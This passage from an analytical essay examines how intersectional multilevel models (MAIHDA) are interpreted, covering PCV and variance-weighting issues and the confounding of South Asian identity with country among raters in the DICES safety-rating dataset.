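Whether the model is circular depends on what "explain" means. Wilkes and Karimi thought it tautological to define strata by race and then use race to explain why the strata differ. In *Clarifications*, "explain" means only that a term accounts for variance, with no claim about causes. The model is not circular in that sense, but researchers who use it don't always keep to it. *A quantitative approach to the intersectional study of mental health inequalities* (2023), a study of young adults in Britain, calls its approach descriptive but also says that intersectional effects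 represent "the impact of experiences of marginalisation and/or privilege", a causal claim that a residual can't establish.

The objection that strata are not contexts also survives as a point about theory, because the equations work equally well either way.

### When the residuals are all zero

If the PCV is 100%, every stratum matches the sum of its main effects, but the strata can still differ widely. In an earlier example with no interaction, 60% of Black women and 30% of White men called a reply unsafe.

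Block, Golder and Golder would conclude that such data do not support intersectionality for this outcome. *Clarifications* rejects that conclusion because it treats intersectionality as a framework for analysis that directs attention to interlocking systems of oppression, not as a hypothesis that one regression could refute. Residuals of zero would mean that a general statement, such as "Black raters are 20 points stricter", holds for both women and men. The British mental health study likewise distinguishes intersectional effects from intersectional experiences.

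Crenshaw's account partly supports each side, because racism and sexism experienced together could produce an additive pattern, while discrimination specifically against Black women could produce an interaction. Block and colleagues test for the interaction. Their rule is useful for testing a claim that the effects of race and gender on ratings are inseparable, but it is too narrow to test everything Crenshaw described.

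But if residuals of zero can't count against intersectionality, as the proponents hold, large residuals can't count as evidence for it. They can show only that general statements about race or gender are inaccurate for some strata.

A PCV of 100% can also be misleading for a statistical reason. *Intersectionality in Digital Health Literacy and Digital Health Application Use in Germany* (2026) reports a PCV of 100% for the use of digital health applications because the software estimated the remaining variance between strata as exactly zero, the lowest possible value. The researchers caution that small interactions could still exist. For digital health literacy, the PCV was 56%, with an interval from 3% to 95%.

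The same thing could easily happen with raters. Suppose a pool the size of the third DICES phase has 24 equal strata, and main effects account for 80% of a 10% VPC, as in the previous section's example. Restricted maximum likelihood would then estimate a PCV of 100% about 44% of the time, even though the interactions are real, compared with about 53% of the time if there were none. These probabilities are so close that researchers could learn almost nothing from a PCV of 100% about whether interactions exist.

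MAIHDA is still useful when the residuals are small or uncertain. *Interaction Effects Are Only a Piece of the Puzzle* (Beccia and Zubizarreta, 2026) presents it as a tool for understanding intersectional inequities more broadly. In 2020, Evans and colleagues listed three goals for it: measuring interactions, mapping average outcomes across strata, and measuring how much people vary within and between strata. A safety team could use the map of averages to see whose judgements its rater pool lacks, whether or not identities affect those judgements additively.

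### Other explanations for the same pattern

Bashir (2026) returned to the argument about equal-sized strata, contending that shrinkage implicitly reweights the data toward a population in which all strata are the same size. The estimated variance between strata would then describe that hypothetical population, not the observed one.

In simulations by Evans and colleagues, MAIHDA's overall mean moves toward the average over people when strata are small, which limits this claim. But Bashir is right about the variance. σ²u measures how widely strata differ when each counts equally, whatever its size. In the invented pool of 100 raters, the four stratum means have a variance of 293 if weighted equally and 179 if weighted by number of raters. With a variance of 400 within strata, the share of variance between strata is 42% with equal weighting and 31% with weighting by size. The second figure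 measures how much strata matter for raters drawn at random from that pool. Bashir considers the VPC and PCV to be MAIHDA's most informative results for intersectionality, and both depend on σ²u, so equal weighting affects them too.

Bashir also argues that no single social theory follows from the pattern MAIHDA finds. Differences between strata might reflect intersecting systems of oppression, or they may have causes that have little to do with identity. *Seeking evidence of intersectional effects in emergency hospital readmissions of adults* (Spencer, Ward and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with data from England. Where there was evidence of intersectional effects, their direction did not always match widely accepted ideas about which groups hold power. These results would be hard to reconcile with a theory that predicts extra disadvantage for marginalised groups, and they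 don't support a theory that allows residuals in either direction, because any result would fit it.

Researchers can learn more by measuring a possible cause than from the residuals alone. *Intersectional inequalities in childhood maltreatment and adolescent emotional problems in England* (2026) found that differences in exposure to maltreatment accounted for about a quarter of the variance between strata in adolescents' emotional problems. This doesn't prove that maltreatment caused the differences in emotional problems.

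Such work is still uncommon. Zubizarreta, Beccia and Platt (2026) write in *Quantitative intersectionality research* that researchers have paid too little attention to measurement error, selection and confounding. Evans and colleagues had already conceded in 2020 that analysts can interpret stratum residuals as interaction effects only if the model omits no relevant variable, and that the same condition applies to fixed interactions.

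### South Asian raters and India

DICES does not meet that condition for South Asian raters, because nearly all of them lived in India. Homan and colleagues included a country variable in earlier models but left it out of the published ones. They instead added "South Asian" to the list of races, and they acknowledge that the resulting variable mixes race, ethnicity and nationality.

They also give two different counts of South Asian raters. Their demographics table lists 46, along with 44 people with no recorded race. Their discussion of limitations mentions 97, with 92 in India and five in the United States. The larger count fits the recruitment plan better, since the first two phases aimed for a balance between the two countries.

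The model seems to have had no South Asian raters from phase 2, even though that phase also recruited in India. The published coefficient for the interaction between South Asian identity and phase 2 is almost exactly zero, with an interval from −3.14 to 3.33, which is what the prior alone would produce. The most likely explanation is that most of the 44 people with no recorded race were Indian raters from phase 2, and that the software dropped their ratings. This doesn't fully reconcile the counts, because 46 and 44 add up to only 90.

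If that is right, the coefficients for South Asian raters describe about 46 people, about 41 of whom lived in India. One of these coefficients, the interaction between South Asian identity and phase 3, may really be a comparison between countries. It is 1.18 (interval 0.62 to 1.74), the largest of the race-by-phase interactions. Everyone in phase 3 lived in the United States, so the interaction compares at most five South Asian raters in that phase with the earlier group, most of whom lived in India, after allowing for how White raters changed between phases.

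The coefficient of 0.50 for South Asian women has the same problem. It could reflect something about being a South Asian woman, or a difference between women and men in India that has nothing to do with race. It could also come from language or from how the project recruited women there. Homan and colleagues note that South Asian women may have lacked cultural context for some of the conversations on which they disagreed most with other raters. That explanation would not apply to a South Asian woman who grew up in the United States.

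Replacing the fixed interaction with a stratum residual would not help. The residual for young South Asian women would include any difference between India and the United States in the gap between women and men. Adding country as a main effect would remove only the general difference in strictness between the two countries and leave the difference in gender gaps in the residual.

Separating the explanations requires different raters. If three of the five South Asian raters in the United States were women, the 95% interval for the gender gap among them would be about ±1.8 standard deviations of raters' leanings. With 25 women and 25 men, it would be about ±0.55. Researchers could then compare this gender gap with the one in India, although even with all 92 Indian raters, the interval for the difference between the two gaps would be about ±0.7. They could also ask every rater how familiar they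 are with American culture and the English used in the conversations, add the answers to the model, and see how much of the residual remains.
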